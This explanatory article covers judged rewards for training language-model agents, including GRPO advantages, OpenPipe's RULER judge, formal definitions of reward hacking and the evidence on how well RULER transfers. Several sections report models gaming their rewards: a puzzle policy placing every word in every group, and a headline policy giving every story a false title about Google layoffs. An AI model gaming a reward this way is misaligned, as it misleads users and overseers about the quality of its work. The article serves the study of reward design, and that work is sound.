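# Judged rewards for training AI agents without labelled data: how general-purpose reward functions work, how they are exploited and how well they transfer

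## Reward functions, judges and reward hacking: the background

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve its mathematics or code, or to train it as an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in several steps and calls software tools.

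For much of what people want from an agent, no program can compute the reward. One option is to have a second language model grade the attempt. Such a grader is called a judge, and a reward that comes from it is a judged reward. In July 2025 the company OpenPipe announced RULER, a judge that scores an agent's attempts side by side. OpenPipe described it as a "universal" reward function that needs no labelled data. How much a general-purpose judge can do depends on how the training works, what people still have to write for the judge, and what happens when a model trains for a long time against an imperfect score.

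### The training loop

One example is OpenPipe's email assistant, ART·E, which its developer Kyle Corbitt described in a 2025 talk, written up as AI Engineer's *How to Train Your Agent*. The agent answers users' questions about their email, such as "When is Sherry's move to Portland targeted for?" It can search the inbox, open a message and return a final answer. It has to choose the search keywords, pick which message to read and decide when it has read enough to answer. The team trained it on the Enron corpus, roughly 500,000 real emails that became public through investigations of the company.

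The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns situations into actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the reward typically arrives once, at the end (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its messages, tool calls, results and final answer. A reward function is anything that turns a trajectory into a number.

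In OpenPipe's open-source library, *Agent Reinforcement Trainer*, the agent usually makes several attempts in parallel, and the software stores each one as a trajectory. The developer's code assigns each trajectory a reward. A server then uses groups of trajectories to adjust the model and loads the new version before the next round starts. The model learns only from how its own attempts scored relative to one another, without seeing an example of a good search. This is the main difference from supervised training, where a model imitates supplied answers.

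Corbitt reports that this was enough to raise a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-14B, from about 40% to 96% on the team's email questions. OpenAI's o3, the best model the team prompted but did not train, reached 90%. These are a developer's figures for its own product on its own test. The run cost about $80 in computing time and took an experienced engineer a week, much of it spent on the environment and the reward.

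### Four sources of reward

Yang and colleagues sort the rewards for language models into rules, language-model judges, and models trained on preferences. The rules are worth splitting into scoring formulas and checks of a result, because the two require different human work.

A developer who writes scoring code by hand decides which features of an attempt matter and how much weight each gets. ART·E had roughly eight such components besides correctness. One gave a small bonus for finishing in fewer turns. Another scored an honest "I could not find it" somewhat below a correct answer and far above a wrong one. The weights are guesses, and the developer has to revisit them after seeing how the trained policy behaves.

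A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the result, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with a known one. Someone has to write the tests or supply the answers, and the task must have an outcome a program can check. The check is also narrow. If the program checks only the answer, a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a sound derivation, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

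A reward model is trained to predict how good an output is. Usually, annotators mark the better output in each of many pairs, and the model learns to score outputs so that the difference between two scores predicts which one an annotator would pick. This requires a large number of human comparisons. Some developers have language models make the comparisons instead, which saves money but trains the reward model on those models' preferences.

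A judge needs no training of its own. The developer writes a prompt that describes the task and asks for a score. The prompt may include a reference answer or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. Yang and colleagues list the familiar weaknesses: judges are affected by the order of the answers, favour long ones, and are less reliable on factually complex tasks.

Developers also mix these sources. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how software environments respond to an agent, combines a judge's rubric score with a rule-based check in a ratio of nine to one. The check is meant to limit how much reward the policy can gain by exploiting the judge.

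### What "no labelled data" leaves in place

ART·E's correctness score came from a judge, and no person graded the attempts. The team gave a language model batches of 20 emails and asked it to write questions a user might ask, together with the answers. A filter removed unrealistic questions, which left a few thousand. During training, the judge received the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and marked the agent's answer as correct or incorrect. People still chose the inboxes, decided what a realistic question looks like, and revised the judge several times to settle which differences in wording or content should still count as correct.

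RULER also does without reference answers. The 2025 documentation of *Agent Reinforcement Trainer* states "no labeled data, expert feedback, or reward engineering required", but it instructs the developer to define the task in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent works under. That prompt is a specification. If it reads only "answer questions from the user's inbox", it doesn't specify whether an invented date is worse than no date, so the score depends on the judge's own training. Wang and colleagues describe the target in such cases as another model's approximation of human values, compressed once more into a score. "No labelled data" can therefore be accurate about individual attempts even though the human specification is in the prompt and in whatever data shaped the judge.

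### From scores to updates: GRPO

A raw score is a poor guide to what the policy should change. If the agent always finds Sherry's moving date, one more correct answer carries no information about which of its choices helped. Older methods dealt with this by training a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced that model with a simple average. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares each reward r_i with the rest of the group:

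A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The result, A_i, is the advantage of attempt i. If one of four attempts at the Sherry question is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If three attempts had succeeded, the single failure would have received −1.73 and each success +0.58, so an attempt with a rare outcome moves the policy most.

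In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a well-chosen keyword and a pointless second search are reinforced equally if they occur in the same successful attempt. Corbitt, in Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, calls this unsatisfying but says it works in practice. Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too sharply. One caps the effect of a large change in a token's probability within one update, and the other penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Practitioners have since changed many details, and Corbitt thinks that what people now call GRPO is probably further from the original than the original was from its predecessors.

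Under this formula, when all attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the learning signal fades. A judge that gives every attempt in a group the same score is therefore useless, even if the scores are right. Adding a constant to all the scores in a group, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change the advantages. A judge can therefore be harsh on one question and generous on the next, as long as it separates the attempts within each group properly.

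The same property can magnify small differences between scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) does, but this matters only when the spread is tiny. If four answers are equally correct and the judge marks one down slightly for being terse, the update discourages terseness as strongly as it would discourage a wrong answer. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias, in which questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right produce larger advantages because their scores have a small spread.

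### Reward hacking

The reward used in training is a proxy for a goal that nobody can write down completely. Reward hacking means raising this proxy reward in ways that do not serve the goal, or that harm it. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for collecting items, so it circled one small area, picking them up again and again, and never finished the race.

Corbitt's team found a clearer case in Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. After about 40 training steps, the reward rose sharply because the model had started putting every word into every group. The checking program gave this a full score because it didn't count the words in each group. No judge was involved, so verifiable rewards can be hacked too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that "reward hacking" covers several distinct mechanisms, from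 fooling a learned reward to tampering with the test environment, and that researchers should not combine them into a single rate.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

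J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Going from π to π′ raises the score but makes the outcome worse. Suppose one version of the email agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and invents answers to the rest, while another answers 65 correctly and admits failure on the other 35. A reward that counts correct answers ranks the first version higher, but a user who is harmed more by a false date than by a missing one would rank the second higher. This one pair is enough to make the reward hackable.

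A simplified reward that leaves out part of the task can rank two behaviours in the opposite order from the true reward, which makes it hackable. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom causes no reversal if the robot always either cleans a given room or leaves it, but it can if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while one that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

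Their general result covers the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions according to probabilities, as language models normally do. Over this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another.

Skalse's summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, sketches the argument for agents that can remember their past. Assume that the proxy is unhackable and that neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. An agent could toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of the two to follow, and changing the weight could give any value in between. So any third policy is worth the same as a coin of some weight α under the true reward, and as a coin of some weight β under the proxy. If α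 and β differ, a coin with a weight halfway between them is worth more than the third policy under one reward and less under the other, which cannot happen if the proxy is unhackable. Hence α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards give the same ranking. The result still holds if only nearly optimal policies are considered. It does not apply to finite sets of policies, but Skalse doubts that this helps much in practice.

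A "universal" reward function is a proxy for the goal of every task. Unless it ranks all policies in the same order as a task's true reward, or one of the two rewards is constant, there is no guarantee that raising it won't lower the true reward. This is equally true of unit tests and of models trained on human votes, so the theorem is no reason to prefer them to a judge. The theorem also doesn't show that training will lower the true reward. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call their definition arguably too strict. It treats a trivial loss the same as a disaster, and it counts reversals that would never occur in training, such as a dishwashing robot that scores badly on its proxy reward but very well on the true one because it solved climate change instead. How often training with a particular judge makes a particular policy worse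 at its task has to be measured by experiment.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition that is easier to measure in experiments. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, a reasonable proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. If the reference is the untrained model, the test is whether training has left the agent worse than it was. An agent that improves and then loses half of its gain therefore does not count as a case of hacking.

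### Three faults behind a bad reward

The definitions identify a bad outcome without identifying its cause, and for a judged reward there are three causes worth keeping apart.

The specification may omit something. The Connections program ran as written, but its code lacked a rule. An email prompt that never mentions invented answers has the same defect, and even a judge that followed it perfectly would have the same gap. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this problem from judges' errors and found that it persists with stronger judges. Even with them, training made answers more complete but less factually correct and less concise.

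The judge can also misapply a sound specification, for example by accepting "June" when the email reads "July". *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise. Noise slows learning but has no consistent direction, so it tends to average out over many attempts. Bias, for instance towards long answers or answers that include assurances of their own correctness, shifts scores in a consistent direction, so its effect accumulates over updates. In GRPO, a bias that raises the scores of all attempts in a group equally cancels out, so the harm comes from biases that favour some attempts over others.

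The remaining fault develops during training, as the policy moves towards outputs on which the judge is unreliable. Wang and colleagues describe how optimisation drives the policy towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, where the score depends mostly on surface features. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, reports that under a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not met rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend under a strong judge. An accuracy figure measured before training can therefore be badly out of date by the end. *DeepSeekMath* anticipated the problem for reward models and tried retraining its reward model on the policy's newer outputs, with a tenth of the older data mixed in.

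Developers can often tell these faults apart by regrading some outputs by hand. If a careful person following the same written instructions also gives the high score, the instructions need changing and a stronger judge will not help. If the person does not, the judge is wrong, and comparing early with late outputs shows whether the error was there from the start or grew as the policy changed. The faults can also occur together. For example, the prompt may not mention length, the judge may slightly favour long answers, and the policy may end up writing answers longer than any the developer tested the judge on.

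## RULER: a language model that scores an agent's attempts side by side

GRPO takes one score for each attempt in a group and uses only how the scores compare with each other, not how high they are overall. OpenPipe designed RULER (Relative Universal LLM-Elicited Rewards) around this property and released it in July 2025 as part of its open-source training library. Kyle Corbitt, one of OpenPipe's founders, announced it in the Hacker News post *Show HN: RULER*. He argued that reinforcement learning had spread slowly outside the large AI laboratories because every new task needs its own reward function, and writing one takes good labelled data, knowledge of the field, or both. He proposed replacing these with RULER, a single function that developers can use for many different tasks.

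### From attempts to scores

The agent attempts the same task several times. These attempts usually begin with the same text, such as the system prompt and the user's question, so RULER includes that text only once. A judge then receives all the attempts in a single request and returns a short explanation and a score between 0 and 1 for each. GRPO uses these scores as rewards. According to OpenPipe's documentation, *RULER*, almost any language model can be the judge. The examples use OpenAI's o3, but OpenPipe says that cheaper models such as Qwen3 32B often work well.

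Ding, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProActor*, reproduce the judge's prompt. It tells the judge that all the attempts had the same goal and asks for a score based on how well each one achieves it. The default rubric has four rules:

- An attempt that achieves the goal should score significantly higher than one that does not.
- An attempt that gets there more efficiently, without unproductive detours, should score higher.
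- A slight difference in quality should give a small difference in score, and a significant one a large difference.
- An attempt that makes progress without finishing may get partial credit.

These rules contain nothing specific to email, jokes or customer service, so the same rubric can be used for all three. They also don't cover honesty or harm done while pursuing the goal, so a developer who cares about either has to address it in the system prompt or write a custom rubric.

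RULER shows the attempts together because, according to OpenPipe, a language model can compare several solutions more easily than it can score one in isolation. Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons* makes an older version of this argument about human ratings. If every action gets a score between 0 and 1, the scores have to be sensitive to slight differences in quality in order to reward small improvements. They also have to be extremely consistent from one judgment to the next, and it is hard to achieve both. RULER relaxes the second requirement, because a score only has to be consistent with the others from the same request.

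OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight attempts. Larger groups cost more, and it warns that very large ones can confuse the judge. But it also suggests enlarging the group when rankings are inconsistent, along with using a more capable judge or adding more specific criteria, so the best size probably depends on the judge and the length of the attempts.

### The system prompt as the specification

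With the default rubric, the judge infers the goal from the agent's instructions. *How Top AI Labs Are Building RL Agents in 2026*, a Daily Dose of Data Science newsletter article, includes two small runs that show how much the wording of those instructions can matter. The agent is given the relevant policy and answers a customer's question about refunds. In the first run, the instruction in the system prompt was to use the retrieved text to answer accurately. With o3 as the judge, an accurate answer scored 0.97, one that invented a 90-day store credit and a telephone hotline scored 0.45, and one that sent the customer elsewhere scored 0.05.

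For the second run, the author changed the prompt to require the agent to use only the retrieved text. The invented answer then scored 0.20, and the judge's explanation mentioned the broken instruction. The author attributes the whole drop to the stricter prompt. That is plausible, but the author also added a fourth answer, slightly reworded the others, and reports only one run of each version.

The difference matters more for training than it appears from the raw scores. In the first run, the invented answer has an advantage of only −0.11, so GRPO would treat it as close to average and barely discourage it, although a developer might take its score of 0.45 as a penalty. In the second run, its advantage is −0.82, so an update would discourage it much more.

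The fourth answer was accurate but wordy, and it scored 0.96, while the concise one scored 0.98. The article attributes this gap to the instruction to use only the retrieved text, but that instruction has nothing to do with length. The preference for brevity more likely came from the rubric's rule about efficiency or from the judge's own training. The developer may well share this preference but did not state it.

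### What dividing by the standard deviation does

OpenPipe's documentation has a simpler example, in which the agent is a comedy writer who has to tell a joke about computers. One attempt is a joke about computers crashing parties, one is a weak pun, and one explains why the sky is blue instead. The judge scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.33, so GRPO gives the attempts advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. These attempts are single replies, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same calculation to complete agent trajectories with tool calls.

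Other scores for three attempts show what the formula keeps and what it discards:

| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.00 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | +0.84, +0.56, −1.40 |
| 0.90, 0.20, 0.10 | +1.40, −0.56, −0.84 |

In GRPO, the spacing between scores matters as well as their ranking. All five groups in the table have the same ranking, and the last two differ only in the middle attempt's score. Lowering that score from 0.8 to 0.2 turns an update that encourages the attempt into one that discourages it. OpenPipe writes that "only the relative rankings matter, not absolute values", which is right about absolute values but wrong that only rankings matter. The default rubric makes sense only if spacing matters, since its third rule covers how far apart the judge should place the scores.

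Some methods do use only the order. *GOPO* (2026) trains on ranked rewards and compares the results with GRPO's. In its experiments, which used a trained reward model to supply the scores, the rank-based version earned higher rewards than GRPO throughout training. The change should have made no difference if GRPO already depended only on rank. In one experiment, the rank-based version reached GRPO's final validation reward early, at step 125. At that point, a GPT-5 judge preferred its outputs to those of the fully trained GRPO model 53% of the time, so the gain was mostly in training speed.

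GRPO magnifies small differences. In the second row of the table, three nearly equal attempts produce as large an update as a good joke, a weak one and a failure. Under the third rule, the scores should differ only slightly in such a case, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the differences large again. Implementations such as *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator, but this hardly helps. A constant of 0.0001 would lower the top advantage in this group from 1.225 to 1.217.

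This becomes more important as the agent improves. In the refund example, the concise and the wordy answer had advantages of +1.02 and +0.97, because two bad answers were in the same group. Once the policy learns to avoid bad answers, a later group might contain two concise and two wordy ones, with scores of 0.98, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.96 and advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The gap between concise and wordy is now about forty times larger, although the judge rates them the same as before. With the large mistakes gone, the judge's small preferences affect training as strongly as its large ones did. Some of these preferences add useful polish, but others are biases that nobody noticed while the attempts still differed in more important ways.

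A developer could skip the division and only subtract the mean. The second group would then have advantages of +0.02, 0 and −0.02, and the first +0.4, 0 and −0.4. But the scale of the scores would matter again, so the policy would learn less from difficult questions if the judge scored them within a narrow range. RULER is supposed to avoid this sort of calibration problem. A developer could also discard groups whose scores are close together, but the right threshold depends on the judge. Training on ranks would still exaggerate small differences, because three attempts of almost equal quality would still be placed first, second and third.

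### Shared faults and the best of several failures

Suppose every attempt in a group by an email agent reports the date in the first message it finds and never checks whether a later message changed it. If the judge lowers every score by the same amount for this, the advantages stay the same and the policy isn't penalized for the fault. The fault can affect the advantages only when at least one attempt in the group avoids it. If the policy checks for a later message 1% of the time, about 4% of groups of four and 8% of groups of eight will contain an attempt that checks. If the policy never checks, training on these groups can't directly reward checking.

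*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a model writes reasoning for a separate executor to use. The reward combines the executor's success with a score for the quality of the reasoning. If a judge gives all the reasoning in a group the same quality score, that score doesn't affect the ranking, and training depends on success alone. RULER probably makes exact ties rarer, because it shows the judge the attempts together and the judge can look for differences. When the differences are trivial, however, a tie would be better.

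The third row of the table shows the opposite case, in which all three attempts failed and scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0. The best of them is still reinforced as strongly as the good joke was. This helps early in training, because a judge can favour the attempt that searched with sensible keywords before giving up, whereas a program that only checks for success would give all three attempts zero and provide no signal. However, the judge may give the highest score to the failure that looks most like a success. If none of the attempts found the right email, the judge might score a confident invented date above an admission that the search failed, and the policy would learn to invent dates.

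Comparing attempts can also help the judge find errors. If three attempts report the date in the first message and the fourth quotes a later correction, the fourth gives the judge evidence against the other three. A judge that saw each attempt separately and had no reference answer might accept all four. This helps only if at least one attempt found the evidence, and even then the judge could assume the other three are right because they agree.

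### The launch results

Corbitt reported results on four tasks that he described as production tasks. Small Qwen 2.5 models trained with RULER did better than the best prompted frontier model on all four, and better than models trained with hand-crafted rewards on three.

The first comparison is mainly evidence that training works. One model was trained on many attempts at the task and the other was only given instructions, so a gap between them is little evidence of the reward's quality. The gap was large on at least one task. A reader of the announcement asked how o3 could "so dreadfully underperform" Qwen as a customer-support agent. A result like this can mean that the trained model became very good, or that the prompt left out something the test required.

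The comparison with hand-crafted rewards is more relevant, but descriptions of it vary. Corbitt wrote that the RULER models "beat" models trained with hand-crafted rewards on three of the four tasks. OpenPipe's documentation says that they "slightly outperform" them. Weights & Biases, which offers the method in its hosted training service, uses the phrase "matching or exceeding" for three of four on its product page, *RULER*. Training runs vary, so a slight lead on three of four tasks is weak evidence that RULER is better. If the two kinds of reward were equally good and each task were a coin toss, RULER would lead on three or more about 31% of the time. The result suggests that RULER can be competitive, which would be useful if it saves the work of writing a reward. OpenPipe estimates that it makes development two to three times faster.

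How impressive this is depends on the quality of the hand-crafted rewards, which OpenPipe also wrote. Such rewards can take a lot of work to build. The one for OpenPipe's email agent, ART·E, used reference answers and about eight smaller components. OpenPipe also had to choose the inbox carefully. According to AI Engineer, a small set of tidy synthetic emails would have made searching much easier, and collecting many people's private inboxes was impractical.

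The agent was more accurate than o3, needed fewer turns and invented fewer answers, according to ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025). It was also meant to be cheap to run. AI Engineer reports that Corbitt, in his talk, put the cost of a thousand searches at $55 for o3 and $8 for the smaller o4-mini. The agent was trained with the hand-crafted reward, so its results are not evidence for RULER, but they show the standard that RULER has to meet without known answers. OpenPipe's published example now uses RULER to train a newer model, Qwen 3.6 27B, to search emails.

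RULER's scores are of limited use for telling whether an agent has improved, so a developer still needs another measure. The judge scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so if all the attempts get better together, the average score may hardly move. OpenPipe could compare its models because it had a separate measure of success for each task. Without known answers, a developer can train with RULER but will have trouble showing that the training worked.

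### How universal is it?

OpenPipe writes that RULER suits "a wide variety" of tasks without modification and that the default rubric works well for most of them, while Weights & Biases tells customers to define the task in the system prompt "and RULER handles the rest". At launch, the evidence for either claim was four tasks, all chosen by the vendor.

On the day of the announcement, a reader asked whether OpenPipe did anything about order bias, a judge's tendency to favour an attempt because of its place in the list. Corbitt said it did not, but that one could judge each group several times in different orders. He added that the bias would be easy to measure by averaging the scores for each position over many runs.

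Position bias is probably less harmful here than it sounds. All the attempts in a group come from the same policy, so no type of behaviour consistently benefits from being first unless the software orders the attempts by their content, such as shortest first. Otherwise the bias acts as noise, which tends to average out. It can still waste a good deal of training. If the judge gives the first of four equally good attempts an extra 0.02, the policy learns from that difference as strongly as it would from one success among four attempts.

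Other tools correct for the order in which attempts are shown. The pairwise judge in Microsoft's *Grader* documentation makes every comparison twice, with the positions swapped, and checks whether the two verdicts agree. Scoring a group of four in every possible order would take 24 requests, but four are enough to put each attempt in each position once. Tournament methods such as ArenaRL replace RULER's single request with a series of head-to-head comparisons.

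No independent group appears to have repeated OpenPipe's four experiments. The closest thing to an outside test is by Ding and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the property company Zillow. Their agent follows a conversation between a customer and a support worker or loan officer. After each turn, it proposes actions for the company's software and marks the ones that are ready to run. For comparison, a language model that could see the whole conversation, including later turns, wrote reference actions.

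The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with several rewards. One measured how closely the proposed actions matched the reference actions. Another was RULER with its default rubric. A third was RULER with two criteria added to that rubric: extra credit for correct early action, and deductions for false or missed triggers. The team also tried mixed rewards, in which the weight of the RULER score rose during training to a maximum of 30%. The table below shows the main results for two sets of conversations. Higher is better in the first two columns of figures, and lower is better in the last.

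| Conversations used for training | Reward | Match with reference actions | Timely actions | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 customer-support | Match with reference | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 100 customer-support | RULER, default rubric | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 100 customer-support | RULER, added criteria | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 774 home-loan | Match with reference | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
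| 774 home-loan | RULER, added criteria | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.036 |
| 774 home-loan | Mixture of the two | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.007 |

In the customer-support conversations, the agent trained with RULER took timelier actions than the agent trained on the reference actions, even with the default rubric. Its actions also matched the reference slightly better. On an index that combines all the measures, the default rubric scored 0.49, the added criteria 0.61 and the match-based reward 0.26. With training on all 5,647 support conversations, RULER with the added criteria had the highest index of the six rewards tested.

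On the home-loan conversations, by contrast, RULER with the same added criteria had the lowest index of eight rewards, and a mixture had the highest. The agent trained with RULER marked actions as ready too often, at 47% of its proposed actions compared with 6% under the match-based reward. The share of its ready actions that were false triggers was also about nine times as large as under the match-based reward. Its match with the reference actions ended 38% below the level before training.

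The added criteria told the judge to penalise false triggers, so a missing rule does not explain this. Part of the reason may be that the judge had the conversation only up to the current turn, while the model that wrote the reference actions had the whole conversation. An action could therefore have looked sensible to the judge even if later turns showed it to be unnecessary. Two of the measures also favour an eager agent. The timing measure counts an action as timely if it comes at any point before the reference window closes, and the combined index rewards a high share of ready actions. This makes RULER's last place on the home-loan data more surprising.

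This experiment provides less evidence about the default rubric. The team dropped it after the test with 100 conversations because the added criteria had done better, and never tried it on the home-loan data. The team also used RULER on single turns, because one score for a whole conversation of 23 or more turns gave the policy too little guidance about which actions had helped. Even with many requests running in parallel, scoring one pass through the support conversations took about 130 minutes.

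The choice of judge seemed to matter less than the choice of task. Ding and colleagues repeated the training on 100 conversations, using GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges, and the match with the reference actions stayed between 0.40 and 0.43. However, they used a mixed reward, at least 70% of which came from the reference actions, so swapping the judge in pure RULER training could have a larger effect.

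## The headline generator: how a learned reward was exploited and repaired

Before he announced RULER, Kyle Corbitt trained a policy against a reward model built from human votes, and the policy learned to exploit it. He wanted a model to write successful titles for Hacker News, a forum where readers vote for the stories they like. He described the experiment in the 2025 talk that AI Engineer wrote up and in a May 2026 interview with Cognitive Revolution.

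Corbitt collected about 100,000 stories with their titles, text and vote counts, and trained a reward model to predict a story's votes from its title and text. The policy then received other stories without their titles and wrote a catchy title for each. Its reward was the predicted number of votes. The only human judgments were votes that readers had already cast on other titles.

For a while the titles improved in ways that Corbitt, a heavy reader of Hacker News, recognised. For example, the policy learned to capitalise only the first letter of a title, as the site's readers prefer. Then the average predicted score jumped from about 3 votes to about 180, because the policy had started giving every story the same title, about Google laying off most of its workforce.

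The two accounts differ on the details. In the talk, Corbitt gives the figure in the title as 80% of the workforce and places the jump around step 1,200. In the interview, he gives 75% and about 100 steps. He was pointing at a graph of the run during the talk and said in the interview that he didn't remember the exact number, so the later step is more likely to be right. Neither account mentions testing the titles on real readers, so the evidence for the early improvement is the predicted score and Corbitt's impression.

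He doesn't say which training algorithm he used, but GRPO's formula shows how training can converge on one such title. Suppose that seven of eight attempts have predicted scores of about 3 and the eighth, the layoffs title, has a score of 180. Its advantage is +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. A difference of one vote between two honest titles changes their advantages by less than 0.02, so the policy learns almost nothing about what makes an honest title good. Once all eight attempts are the layoffs title, every advantage is zero, and the scores no longer push the policy back towards honest titles.

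### Why a good predictor failed

Corbitt published a vote predictor for Hacker News in October 2024, probably the same one or a closely related one. According to a summary of Corbitt's post, *Using Reinforcement Learning and $4.80 of GPU Time*, the predictor learned from 114,000 stories, and its predictions were typically off by a factor of about three. In the forum discussion of that post, kcorbitt (2024) explained that the predictor is built like an ordinary language model, except that its last layer outputs a single number instead of a score for every possible next token.

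An error of a factor of three is tolerable when votes depend so much on luck, and Corbitt says the predictions correlated strongly with the real scores. But those scores were for titles written by people, who rarely submit a story under an unrelated title. The predictor received both the title and the text, but its data contained few mismatches from which it could learn that a mismatch matters. It could do well by recognising which subjects and phrasings attract votes. A commenter in the 2024 discussion had a similar worry about including authors and dates, warning that the model "will use the easiest discriminator it can".

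Corbitt knew the predictor had limits. When another reader asked what it predicted for Corbitt's own post, he replied that the post was a little out of distribution, because the model was trained only on stories with text on the site itself and his was an external link. The policy's false titles were much further from the training data.

Reward models for robots have a similar weakness. *Position* (2026) tested three of them on pairs of attempts and found that they ranked the attempts less accurately as tasks required finer execution. On tool use, they were only modestly better than chance. They gave high scores to signs of progress that had accompanied success in their training data, and penalised bad behaviour too little. *Position* proposes including more failures in the training data. For the title predictor, this would mean adding stories with false titles and low scores.

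The predictor may not have been wrong about votes. Corbitt said in his talk that a story with the layoffs title would probably be voted up. If he was right, the prediction may have been reasonable for a single post, and the mistake was using votes as the goal when Corbitt also wanted the title to be true. A more accurate predictor would not have fixed that. The prediction is much less believable for the thousandth post with the same title, but the predictor scored each title separately and couldn't account for repetition.

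### Low error does not guarantee low regret

Fluri and colleagues studied the general problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). They show that a reward model can have a low error on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret. Regret is the amount of true reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give the normalised version that Fluri and colleagues use:

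regret = (best value − value achieved) / (best value − worst value)

It is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

A simplified version of the headline case shows how a predictor with low average error can still lead to high regret. Suppose that one title in 100,000 is a false layoffs story that deserves 3 votes, that the predictor gives it 180, and that every other prediction is exact. The average error on the data is 177 / 100,000, or about 0.002 votes, which is too small for any ordinary test to detect. If a policy writes only this title, the predictor's average error on the policy's output is 177 votes.

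More generally, if the average error is ε and some kind of output makes up a share p of the data, the error on that kind of output can be as large as ε/p. If the set of possible outputs is fixed and all of them occur in the data, a small enough ε therefore rules out a large error on any of them. But for any ε above zero, the outputs that the policy learns to produce can be so rare in the data that a large error on them is still possible. With free text, most possible outputs never occur in the data.

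The 2026 statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its main title with Lambert's textbook, describes two common defences. One averages the scores of several reward models, and the other subtracts a penalty where the score is uncertain. Averaging reduces errors specific to one model, but it would probably have helped little here, because several predictors trained on the same votes would all have learned that news of huge layoffs at Google is popular.

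High regret also doesn't necessarily mean harm. Marklund and colleagues argue that comparing an agent with the best possible policy can't distinguish a mediocre result from a damaging one, and they propose comparing it with what would have happened without the agent. For Hacker News, that is the title the submitter would have written. A dull but accurate title may be much worse than the best one and still better than the submitter's. The layoffs title, however, is worse than almost anything a submitter would write.

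Fluri and colleagues' result rules out a guarantee, but a reward can still remain reliable in practice. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The team checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key that the judge never saw. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed steady as the answers changed. A title has no answer key, so Corbitt would have needed new votes or human ratings to run a similar check.

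How well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness in training also depends on the test data. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much they improved a policy. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a separate public benchmark, was negatively correlated with that improvement and was a much worse guide to it than accuracy on examples from the training set. A developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score may therefore pick a worse one for the task.

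### The second judge

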